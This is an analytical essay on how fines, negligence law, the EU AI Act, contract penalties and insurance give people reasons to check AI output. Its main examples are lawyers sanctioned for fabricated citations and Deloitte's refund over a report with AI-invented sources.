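| Situation | Cost of checking | Unchecked briefs with a fabrication | Fabrications discovered | Fabrications the check catches | Break-even loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic example | $600 | 5% | 50% | 100% | $24,000 |
| Less thorough check | $600 | 5% | 50% | 80% | $30,000 |
| Brief written by a chatbot without a legal database | $600 | 50% | 50% | 100% | $2,400 |
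| Opponents and courts use checking software | $600 | 5% | 95% | 100% | $12,632 |
| Lawyer uses checking software | $50 | 5% | 50% | 80% | $2,500 |

The fine only has to make up part of the amount. If publicity about an order would cost a lawyer $20,000 in future work, a $4,000 fine is enough in the basic example. The fine would have to be larger for a lawyer who has few clients to lose or is about to retire. Malpractice insurance could also reduce the lawyer's own loss.

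A $24,000 fine is not necessarily desirable. In the basic example, lawyers have to check 20 briefs, at a total cost of $12,000, to prevent one brief with fabrications. The checks are worthwhile only if such a brief does at least $12,000 of harm. The fees in *Williams* came to about $8,000, but that excludes the court's time, the delay, and the risk that a judge relies on an invented case. This has happened in Georgia, where a trial court signed an order, drafted by one side's lawyer, that relied on cases that did not exist. The problem came to light only on appeal.

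### Did these lawyers know the risk?

The chance of a fabrication depends heavily on how the lawyer uses AI. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) had eight versions of ChatGPT write 92 legal documents each, then checked the roughly 8,000 citations they produced. The early GPT-3.5 models fabricated around 25% of their citations. The best GPT-4o version, from 2024, fabricated 1.23%, but GPT-5.1, released in 2025, fabricated 6.57%. These figures count only cases that did not exist or whose names did not match their citations, so they leave out false quotations and misreadings of real cases.

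If errors occur independently, a 6.57% error rate would put at least one fabrication in about half of unchecked ten-citation briefs. The break-even fine is then about $2,400. A lawyer who let this chatbot write a brief and knew its error rate would have good reason to check it, even if a fine like the one in *Mata* were the only penalty.

Some of the lawyers in these cases probably skipped the check because they did not know how often the AI was wrong, not because the fine was too small. The lawyers in *Mata* had not realised ChatGPT could invent cases. In *Doiban*, the lawyer said his staff had copied citations from a legitimate-looking website found through a search engine, and that nobody had checked them in a legal database. He also said Google's AI answers would confirm that many of the fake cases were real.

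For a lawyer who trusts AI too much, a published fine is useful mainly as a warning that AI makes mistakes, so doubling the fine may add little. The size of the fine matters more to lawyers who know the risk and use a system that is usually right. Those lawyers may become harder to deter as AI improves.

Legal research products also make mistakes, even those that draw on databases of real cases. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* cites a 2025 study by Magesh and colleagues that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in leading products, so a lawyer who relies on a reputable product still has to check its citations. These rates are not comparable with those from Liu and colleagues, who used a different measure.

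### Automated citation checking

Software can make checking much cheaper. If it costs $50 per brief and catches 80% of fabrications, a lawyer who stands to lose a total of $2,500 has enough reason to use it. But the lawyer then has less reason to check by hand, because only 1% of briefs would still contain a fabrication. A further $600 check by hand would be worthwhile only if the lawyer stood to lose at least $120,000. The software could make that check cheaper too, for example by displaying the relevant passage from each case.

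Opponents and courts can use the same software. If their use of it raised the chance of detection from 50% to 95%, the break-even loss for a lawyer checking by hand would fall from $24,000 to about $12,600. For a lawyer who also had the software, it would be about $1,300, less than the median fine in Rodriguez's sample.

Liu and colleagues tested how well AI can check legal citations. They took 1,000 excerpts from briefs filed before ChatGPT existed and put errors into half of them, then added 300 AI-generated descriptions of what courts had decided. The errors included nonexistent cases, mismatched names, wrong page numbers, altered quotations and false descriptions of rulings. The best system, which used GPT-5 to search legal databases in several steps, caught 84.4% of the errors. GPT-5 without searching caught 58.2%, if the reported gain of 26.2% is in percentage points.

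The system reliably spotted nonexistent cases and mismatched names. It caught 95.2% of altered quotations and 83.2% of false descriptions, but only 52.8% of wrong page numbers, partly because it did not always have access to the original page numbers. It also raised many false alarms. Its F1 score, which combines the share of errors caught with the share of warnings that are correct, was 55.0%. If both figures cover the same warnings, about six in ten warnings were wrong.

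A lawyer can resolve a false alarm in a few minutes by looking up the case. A court would do far more damage if it fined lawyers based on these warnings alone, so a person would have to confirm each one first. GPT-5 dates from 2025, and newer models may do better. The system averaged 15.3 steps per excerpt, so running it on every brief could be expensive. Some litigants can't afford the commercial databases that make checking easier, and Liu and colleagues recommend better public access to court decisions.

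Judges also want lawyers to do more than catch fake citations. In *Williams*, Lagesen wrote that generating a brief with AI and then simply checking its citations "bears no resemblance to the competent practice of law". A fine for fabricated citations gives lawyers a reason to look up cases, but a much weaker reason to assess the argument.

### Have the sanctions failed to deter?

Rodriguez concludes that they have. Fake citations have become more common in court records since *Mata*, and several judges have written that earlier penalties did not work. Vaquill's count of Charlotin's database gives the following numbers of American decisions involving lawyers:

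| Year | Decisions |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 4 |
| 2024 | 14 |
| 2025 | 207 |
| 2026, to 10 October | 361 |

The increase shows that fines have not eliminated the problem, but not that they had no effect. The database counts decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on fabricated material, along with a few where AI use remained unconfirmed. It does not count briefs that lawyers wrote with AI and then checked, so it can't be used to calculate what share of AI-assisted briefs contain fabrications.

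Suppose lawyers file 10,000 AI-assisted briefs in one year, 5% contain fabrications, and courts identify 10% of those. That produces 50 decisions. A few years later, lawyers file 60,000 such briefs and only 2% contain fabrications, but courts identify 30% of them. The number of decisions rises to 360, even though lawyers have become much more careful.

All of these have probably changed since 2023. Rodriguez cites a 2025 survey in which 54% of lawyers at private firms said they used generative AI at work. Judges and opponents now know to look for fake cases, and Charlotin's database has become better known, so people are more likely to send him decisions. Liu and colleagues point out that newer models cite more cases per document, and more obscure ones, which gives lawyers more to check.

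Delays make the trend harder to interpret. The brief in *Doiban* dates from November 2024, but the fine came 16 months later. Many decisions from 2026 therefore concern briefs filed before the Oregon formula existed or before *Couvrette* made the news. Growth has also slowed. The number of decisions rose about fifteenfold from 2024 to 2025, and at the current pace it will a little more than double in 2026.

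Rodriguez has stronger evidence for the claim that some lawyers ignore penalties and warnings. One lawyer filed fabricated citations on three occasions, and the lawyers in *Couvrette* filed six more fake cases after their opponents pointed out the first two. But these lawyers appear in the records because they did not change, and the records omit lawyers who read about *Mata* and started checking their citations.

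A better test would compare similar courts before and after one of them adopted a fixed schedule of fines, as Oregon's appeals court did in December 2025. Researchers could check every citation in a random sample of briefs filed there before and after the change, and do the same for appeals courts in states without a schedule. If the share of briefs with fabricated citations fell further in Oregon, the schedule would be a plausible cause.

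The researchers would have to date each brief by when it was filed, not when the court responded. They would also need to separate lawyers from people representing themselves, who account for most of the American cases in the database and may never have heard of the fines. The federal court in Oregon would be a poor comparison because it adopted the formula within days. Lawyers in neighbouring states may also have read about Oregon's fines, which would make the effect look smaller than it was.

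In its public *Notice Regarding Court Imposition of Sanctions for Submission of Fabricated Authority*, the Oregon Court of Appeals tells anyone using generative AI to verify that each case exists, contains the quoted words, and reasonably supports the claim. A lawyer might start checking because of these instructions rather than the schedule of fines. Courts could separate the two effects by sending the notice to a random half of lawyers who file an appeal.

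### Should the opponent have to check?

Opponents are well placed to find fake citations because they have to read the brief to answer it. Some judges expect them to report such errors, including a Texas judge who said in *Elizondo v. City of Laredo* that all parties should help by alerting the court. Professional rules in many states also require lawyers to report serious dishonesty by other lawyers. But a duty to report what they find doesn't require lawyers to look up every case.

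A general duty to check the other side's citations would make errors more likely to be found, but it would also make careful parties pay for the checking. A company with a large legal team could afford this more easily than a tenant or an injured worker. Fee awards reduce the problem because they reimburse the party that found the errors and increase the careless lawyer's loss. But they don't cover a search that finds no errors, so a party that expects most briefs to be clean still has little financial reason to check them all.

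Rule 11 can also discourage opponents from telling the court about fake cases. An opponent that wants to ask for sanctions must first notify the side that filed the brief and wait 21 days. If that side corrects or withdraws the brief within this period, known as the safe harbour, it escapes sanctions on that request. The opponent can mention the fake cases in its own brief without waiting, but may then lose the chance to recover its fees.

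Rodriguez proposes four changes:

- The committee that oversees the rule should explain what a reasonable inquiry into AI output involves. At a minimum, lawyers would have to confirm that each case exists and supports the argument, and could not delegate this responsibility to anyone else or to software.
- Judges who start proceedings themselves should ask whether the lawyer acted reasonably, and should not have to find bad faith.
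- The safe harbour should not protect briefs that cite nonexistent authorities.
- Judges should be able to award fees even when the opponent has not requested sanctions.

The second change would matter most in the federal appeals circuit that includes New York, where judges must find bad faith before sanctioning a lawyer on their own initiative. In *United States v. Cohen*, a lawyer cited three fake cases that he believed another lawyer had found. The judge described this as extreme carelessness at most and imposed no sanction. The appeals court that created the requirement worried that lawyers would hold back legitimate arguments if a judge could penalize an honest mistake without giving them a chance to withdraw it. That concern applies less to invented cases, because a lawyer can leave them out without giving up any real argument.

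Removing the safe harbour is more debatable. Rodriguez argues that the safe harbour lets careless lawyers escape sanctions and repeat their mistake. But it also gives them a strong reason to correct a brief quickly, before the error does more harm. His proposal would preserve part of that incentive by letting judges treat a correction as grounds for a lighter sanction. It is hard to tell how often the safe harbour protects careless lawyers, because judges themselves started all 50 proceedings he studied, and the safe harbour does not apply to those. Lawyers who quietly corrected their briefs within 21 days would not appear in his sample.

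Critics of tougher sanctions can point to the 1983 version of Rule 11, which made sanctions mandatory. Lawyers complained that it discouraged novel arguments and led to many side disputes over whether someone had broken the rule, and the Supreme Court made sanctions optional again in 1993. Rodriguez replies that citing invented cases is not legitimate advocacy. That answers the objection for nonexistent cases, but his explanatory note extends the change to "other false representations of law". Lawyers often disagree about what a real case means, so this wording could revive the same disputes.

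If courts awarded fees more often, the total penalty would be closer to the harm, although the amount would still depend on the opponent's bills. If courts discover only half of all fabrications, the expected-fine principle calls for a penalty of about twice the harm, so courts would have to add a fine to the fee award. The lawyer also has to be able to pay the penalty. By June 2026, the lead lawyer in *Couvrette* had not paid even the $15,500 fine, and the judge had ordered him to explain why he should not be held in contempt.

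## Laws, contracts and insurance: what caps a penalty

Only the part of a penalty that can be collected from a person gives them a reason to check. Statutes, courts, the person's savings and insurance limit that amount. The law also determines what triggers the penalty, which may be an error, a missing check, or a failure to follow procedure. If a rule punishes employers for failing to train their staff, a trained employee who signs without reading may face no penalty.

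### Fines under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act sets stricter duties for AI systems it classes as high-risk, including many used in hiring, lending, education and the courts. *Article 14* of the Act requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret and override its output, and stop it, and they must stay aware of automation bias.

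Article 14 requires an actual check in only one case, remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. This rule does not apply to police, border and asylum work if it is disproportionate under EU or national law.

Under Article 26, deployers must follow the instructions for use and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*. The law firm Taylor Wessing quotes the Act's definition of a deployer, which is any person or organisation using an AI system "under its authority", except for personal purposes. So a bank that gives its loan officers a credit-scoring system is the deployer, and the officers are not. A self-employed consultant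 who picks her own system is both deployer and decision-maker.

Article 99 of the Act, as adopted by the European Union (2024), caps the fine for breaking these duties at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A bank with a turnover of €10 billion could face a fine of up to €300 million for breaching Article 26. For banned uses of AI, Orrick's *The EU AI Act* (2024) gives a maximum of €35 million or 7%. Under an amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the cap for companies slightly too big to count as small businesses is the lower of the two amounts. For a firm with a turnover of €100 million that breaches Article 26, that is €3 million.

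These fines punish failures to follow procedure. A bank could break Article 26 by leaving oversight to untrained staff, even if every loan decision turned out right. It could also comply fully while a well-trained officer with the authority to override the system signs everything without reading it. Regulators can see that a bank appointed and trained someone but, as Andreas Bauer points out in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, they cannot easily see whether that person can catch errors. He cites a study of 40 clinicians reading knee scans, in which automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance.

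The fine also falls on the bank, and the most it can pass on to the officer may still be the £3,000 bonus. Some other rules apply to individuals directly. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) explain in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that employees of regulated firms answer to their employer and sometimes also to the regulator, and that British financial regulation makes this explicit. But they consider the firm responsible for preventing rubber-stamping, through training and organisational processes.

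None of the high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for systems used in areas such as hiring and lending, but the amending regulation postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, they now start on 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private bank could therefore use a credit-scoring system that was on the market before December 2027 for years without coming under Article 26.

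### Damages in the European Union

People harmed by an AI error have to rely on other laws for compensation. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make such claims easier to prove in court. It withdrew the proposal in February 2025 and has not replaced it, so a claim against a careless bank or doctor depends mainly on existing national law.

The revised Product Liability Directive, which EU member states must write into national law by 9 December 2026, will make claims against developers easier. Developers may have to disclose evidence, and if technical complexity makes a claim excessively difficult to prove, courts can presume that the product was defective or that it caused the harm. The developer then has to prove otherwise. The directive covers injury and damage to property or data, so an applicant wrongly refused a loan could not use it. It gives developers a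 reason to lower the error rate p, but it does not make employees pay for skipping a check.

| Rule | What triggers payment | Who pays | What an employee who skips a check can lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | A design that people cannot oversee effectively | Developer | Nothing directly |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Failure to assign competent, trained people with authority | Deployer, usually the employer | Nothing directly |
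| Product Liability Directive | Harm from a defective product | Manufacturer, including a software developer | Nothing directly |
| American negligence law | Harm from a lack of reasonable care | The careless person, their employer, or both | Personal assets, unless the employer or an insurer pays |

### Negligence and the cost of a check

American courts usually judge harm caused by a service by asking whether the provider took reasonable care. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, explain who is liable if the provider did not. The careless person is liable, and so is their employer if they were acting within the scope of their job, even if the employer did nothing wrong. An employer can also be liable for its own failure to hire carefully or supervise properly. A business that hires an independent contractor is not normally liable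 for the contractor's carelessness if it did nothing wrong itself. A hospital may therefore have to pay for the mistake of a doctor it employs, while a doctor who works there as a contractor would normally face the claim alone.

To decide what care was reasonable, courts often use a test named after the American judge Learned Hand. A person is negligent if they skipped a precaution that would have cost less than the expected harm it would have prevented. If H is the harm from an error, failing to check is negligent when

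c < pqH.

For the accounts clerk, skipping the check is negligent if an error would do more than $125 of harm. That threshold rises to $6,250 once the AI's error rate has fallen to 0.1%, so the legal duty to check shrinks as AI improves.

Unlike a fine for every mistake, negligence law penalizes clerks for failing to check the AI's recommendation. A clerk who can prove they really checked it owes nothing for an error they missed.

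The test requires a court to know how burdensome checking would have been and how much it would have helped. Htin argues in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* that this burden is undefined for opaque systems. A hospital may use an AI because it detects patterns in scans that doctors cannot see. Doctors cannot verify those findings by looking at the scans, so the burden of checking is effectively infinite and nobody is negligent under the test.

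That is true only if the doctor has nothing but the scan to go on. A biopsy or another type of scan would provide independent evidence at a known price. The quantity q is probably harder to establish, because a court would have to decide how often a careful doctor would have caught this kind of error.

Htin also warns that courts may reason backwards from the accident and assume that someone failed to take care. The penalty would then depend on the error, and people who had checked would be penalized too. Htin's example of a "liability sponge", a person who takes the blame for a system's failure, is the safety driver in a self-driving Uber that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The car had failed to classify the pedestrian correctly, and the driver had been streaming a television show. Uber settled with the victim's family, but the driver was charged with negligent homicide.

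Htin would require employers to train staff on how the system fails and to design work that keeps people engaged, for instance by having judges write down their reasoning before they see a risk score. If an AI caused harm that nobody could explain, courts would presume the developer negligent unless it had followed a recognised risk-management standard. These duties would be easier to verify than a person's attention. But like Article 26, they reward procedure, so a judge could comply by writing down a reason in ten seconds and then adopting the AI's score.

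### When the decision-maker cannot pay

People whose assets are worth less than the harm they might cause have too little reason to prevent it. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, and Bauer traces it to work by Shavell and by Summers in the 1980s. He also cites Che and Spier, who show that a business can arrange its finances to protect its assets from liability claims.

Suppose a self-employed accountant has $100,000 in assets, and an AI error in a client's accounts would do $500,000 of harm. The AI is wrong in 2% of cases. A check costs $900 and catches 75% of errors, and the client discovers half of any errors left in the accounts. The check prevents an average of $7,500 of harm, so it is well worth doing.

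If the accountant had to pay for every discovered error and could afford to, checking would save $3,750 in expected damages. But the accountant has only $100,000 to lose, so checking saves just $750. The accountant therefore skips the check, and would still skip it if the damages were raised to $5 million.

Under a negligence rule, the same $100,000 is enough. An accountant who doesn't check has a 1% chance of losing all of it, an expected loss of $1,000, while one who can prove they checked loses nothing. A $900 check is therefore worth paying for. When people have little money, a penalty for not checking can work where a penalty for errors fails, but it requires evidence of what the accountant did.

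Making the employer pay avoids the problem for the victim, but the employer still has to motivate an employee who can lose very little. *The Institutional Window* notes that in some systems the state or a shared compensation fund pays instead. The professional then has even less at stake.

### Penalty clauses that courts won't enforce

A contract can set a penalty in advance, but courts may refuse to enforce it. In the leading English case, *Cavendish v Makdessi* (2015), a businessman had sold most of his company and then broken a promise not to compete with it. The UK Supreme Court held that a clause is an unlawful penalty only if its burden is "out of all proportion to any legitimate interest" in having the promise kept. In a case decided at the same time, a motorist had to pay £85 for overstaying in a free car park because the operator had a legitimate interest in running its parking scheme.

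American courts compare the agreed sum with the actual or anticipated loss, not with any wider interest. Under the expected-fine principle, a client who discovers one error in five would need a penalty of five times the loss, which an American court would probably not enforce.

The table uses the largest multiples that Bauer assumes courts will enforce and shows how often clients must discover errors for those multiples to be enough.

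| Legal system | Treatment of agreed penalties | Largest multiple of the loss | Lowest θ at which it is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Must reflect actual or anticipated loss | 1 | 100% |
| Austria | Judges can reduce them | 2 | 50% |
| England and India | Must be proportionate to a legitimate interest | 4 | 25% |
| Germany, contracts negotiated between businesses | Judges have little power to reduce them | 25 | 4% |

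These multiples are rough. The English figure comes from a loan dispute in which the courts accepted a default interest rate four times the normal one, and they might have accepted a higher rate. The German multiple does not apply to standard terms. For standard terms in construction contracts, a German court has limited penalties to about 5% of the price.

Businesses can sometimes avoid the penalty doctrine by turning the fine into a bonus. A client who would have paid $10,000 and demanded $4,000 back after an error can instead pay $6,000 and add $4,000 if no error appears within a year. The incentive is the same, but the $4,000 is now part of the price, not a penalty for breach. Bauer therefore argues that strict penalty law burdens society with no more than the effort of redrafting contracts. But a client can withhold only what it would otherwise have paid. It would have to offer a $40,000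 bonus to put $40,000 at stake on a $10,000 job without a fine, and most of that bonus would be rent, meaning pay beyond what is needed to get someone to take the job.

### Would courts protect human oversight?

Bauer uses a model to examine whether courts might enforce larger penalties to protect human oversight itself. A client buys AI-assisted work, such as an audit, from a firm that claims its staff can catch the AI's mistakes. The client can't tell whether this is true. The firm can make its claim believable by promising to pay a large sum if an error gets through, since that promise is riskier for a firm whose staff can't catch errors.

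To compensate the client fully on average, the payment must be at least the value of the work divided by the chance of proving an error. That chance falls if the client reviews the work with the same AI model that produced it, because the model may repeat its mistake. If the client could otherwise prove 85% of errors but misses 40% of those by using the same model, it can prove only 51%, and the payment must be almost twice the value of the work.

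Under *Cavendish*, a court could enforce this larger payment if it recognised an interest in keeping people who can step in when the AI fails. Bauer sees a circle here. Firms keep such people only if clients will pay for them, clients pay only if the firm's promise is believable, and the promise is believable only if courts will enforce it. He writes this as

m′ = 1 + λF(m),

where m is the multiple of the loss that businesses expect courts to enforce, and m′ is the average multiple that courts then do enforce. F(m) is the share of cases in which m is high enough to make a promise believable. The extra multiple that courts allow when they recognise the interest is λ, which Bauer sets at 3 for England.

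If English businesses expect a multiple of 2, promises work in about 46% of cases. The average multiple is then 2.38, which raises expectations further, until they reach 4. If businesses expect 1.5, promises work in only 1% of cases and the multiple falls back to 1. The threshold between these two outcomes is about 1.77, so two countries with the same law and technology could end up with very different contracts.

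*Three Ceilings* (Bauer, 2026) shows that courts limit the penalty a firm can promise on small jobs, while the firm's capital limits it on large ones. If courts enforce penalties of up to 4 times a job's value and the firm has $1 million in assets and insurance, capital becomes the limit on jobs worth more than $250,000. If the firm's insurer stops covering AI errors and leaves it with $150,000, that threshold drops to $37,500. On a $100,000 job, the firm can then promise only 1.5 times the job's value.

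In *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, that is below the dividing line. If enough firms stay in this position for long enough, courts no longer see an interest worth protecting, and the multiple stays at 1 even after insurance returns. Bauer looks at 24 combinations of legal system and type of work. Believable promises are possible in 12 with insurance and in four without it.

The model is more useful as a warning than as a forecast. Bauer calibrated it from legal sources and his own assumptions rather than from data on contracts or judgments. He knows of no court that has recognised maintaining professional skill as a legitimate interest. He discloses that he runs a compliance advisory firm, and such firms could benefit if oversight promises became common. A computer has checked part of the proofs, but that cannot show whether judges recognise the interest only where the market could sustain believable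 promises, as he assumes. A German judge could more simply cite Article 14, which already treats effective human oversight as something the law protects.

### Insurance that pays for the mistake

Even when courts enforce a penalty, insurance can remove most of its effect. Suppose the accountant buys a $1 million policy with a $5,000 deductible. Checking then saves the accountant $37.50 in expected losses, down from $750 without insurance. The client is much better protected, but the accountant has almost no financial reason to check.

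An insurer could restore the incentive by charging careful firms less. Htin argues that insurers apply the Learned Hand test in this way, since a firm will adopt a precaution that costs less than it saves in premiums. But the insurer then has to find out who really checks, which is the same problem the employer had. It may see more claims than any one employer, but most will involve errors that someone discovered.

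In 2026, many American insurers began excluding AI from their policies. Rosanes (2026), in *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*, describes a standard clause, available since January, that removes cover for injury and property damage arising from generative AI. The clause is for commercial general liability policies, which cover businesses against claims by outsiders. By April, Chubb, Travelers, AIG, Berkshire Hathaway and W.R. Berkley had filed to use this or a similar clause. A review of state filings found 2,369 exclusion records in force across 49 states by mid-year. Rosanes (2026), in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, reports that no standard state-approved product replaces the lost cover.

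A different kind of policy, errors and omissions insurance, normally covers mistakes in professional work. Bauer's calculations assume that this cover disappears, which goes further than the January clause. But according to Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI*, the exclusions are spreading to professional policies as well, and most customers have not checked whether theirs contains one. Saini (2026), in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*, reports that the head of the insurance broker Marsh has warned that broad exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty".

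An exclusion gives the accountant more reason to check, because it raises the expected saving from $37.50 back to $750. That is still less than the $900 the check costs in this example, and a client who loses $500,000 can now recover at most $100,000. The standard clause excludes losses based on their connection to generative AI, so a careful check does not appear to restore the cover. A firm that wants its insurer to pay also has a reason not to record its use of AI, and errors would be harder to trace without that record.

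### Indemnities and refunds

A developer can promise in its contract to cover a customer's losses. Gabison and Xian expect developers to be reluctant to do this, because they cannot foresee how customers will use their systems. Microsoft has promised to cover copyright claims, but that risk is narrower than the risk of a wrong diagnosis or a bad loan. A broad indemnity for wrong recommendations would weaken the customer's incentive to check them, as full developer liability would. A developer could limit this effect by covering only part of the loss.

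A refund makes the firm that sold flawed work return some of its fee. In October 2025 the Associated Press reported that Deloitte Australia would repay the final instalment of a government contract worth about A$440,000. Deloitte's report on the welfare system had cited academic works that did not exist and included an invented quotation attributed to a court judgment. The firm had used generative AI for part of the work. An outside academic spotted the errors after the government had published the report.

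The refund shows that a client can recover money for unchecked AI output without going to court, at least when the errors are as easy to prove as a nonexistent source. It is not evidence that refunds make people check. Nobody has compared Deloitte's checking before and after the repayment, and bad publicity may have hurt the firm more than losing the money did. The refund also doesn't show that the people who wrote or approved the report lost any pay.

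A refund is also limited to the fee, however much harm the error does. With the accountant's probabilities, the risk of having to return all A$440,000 would justify spending up to A$3,300 on a check. That might pay for looking up every reference, but probably not for redoing the analysis.
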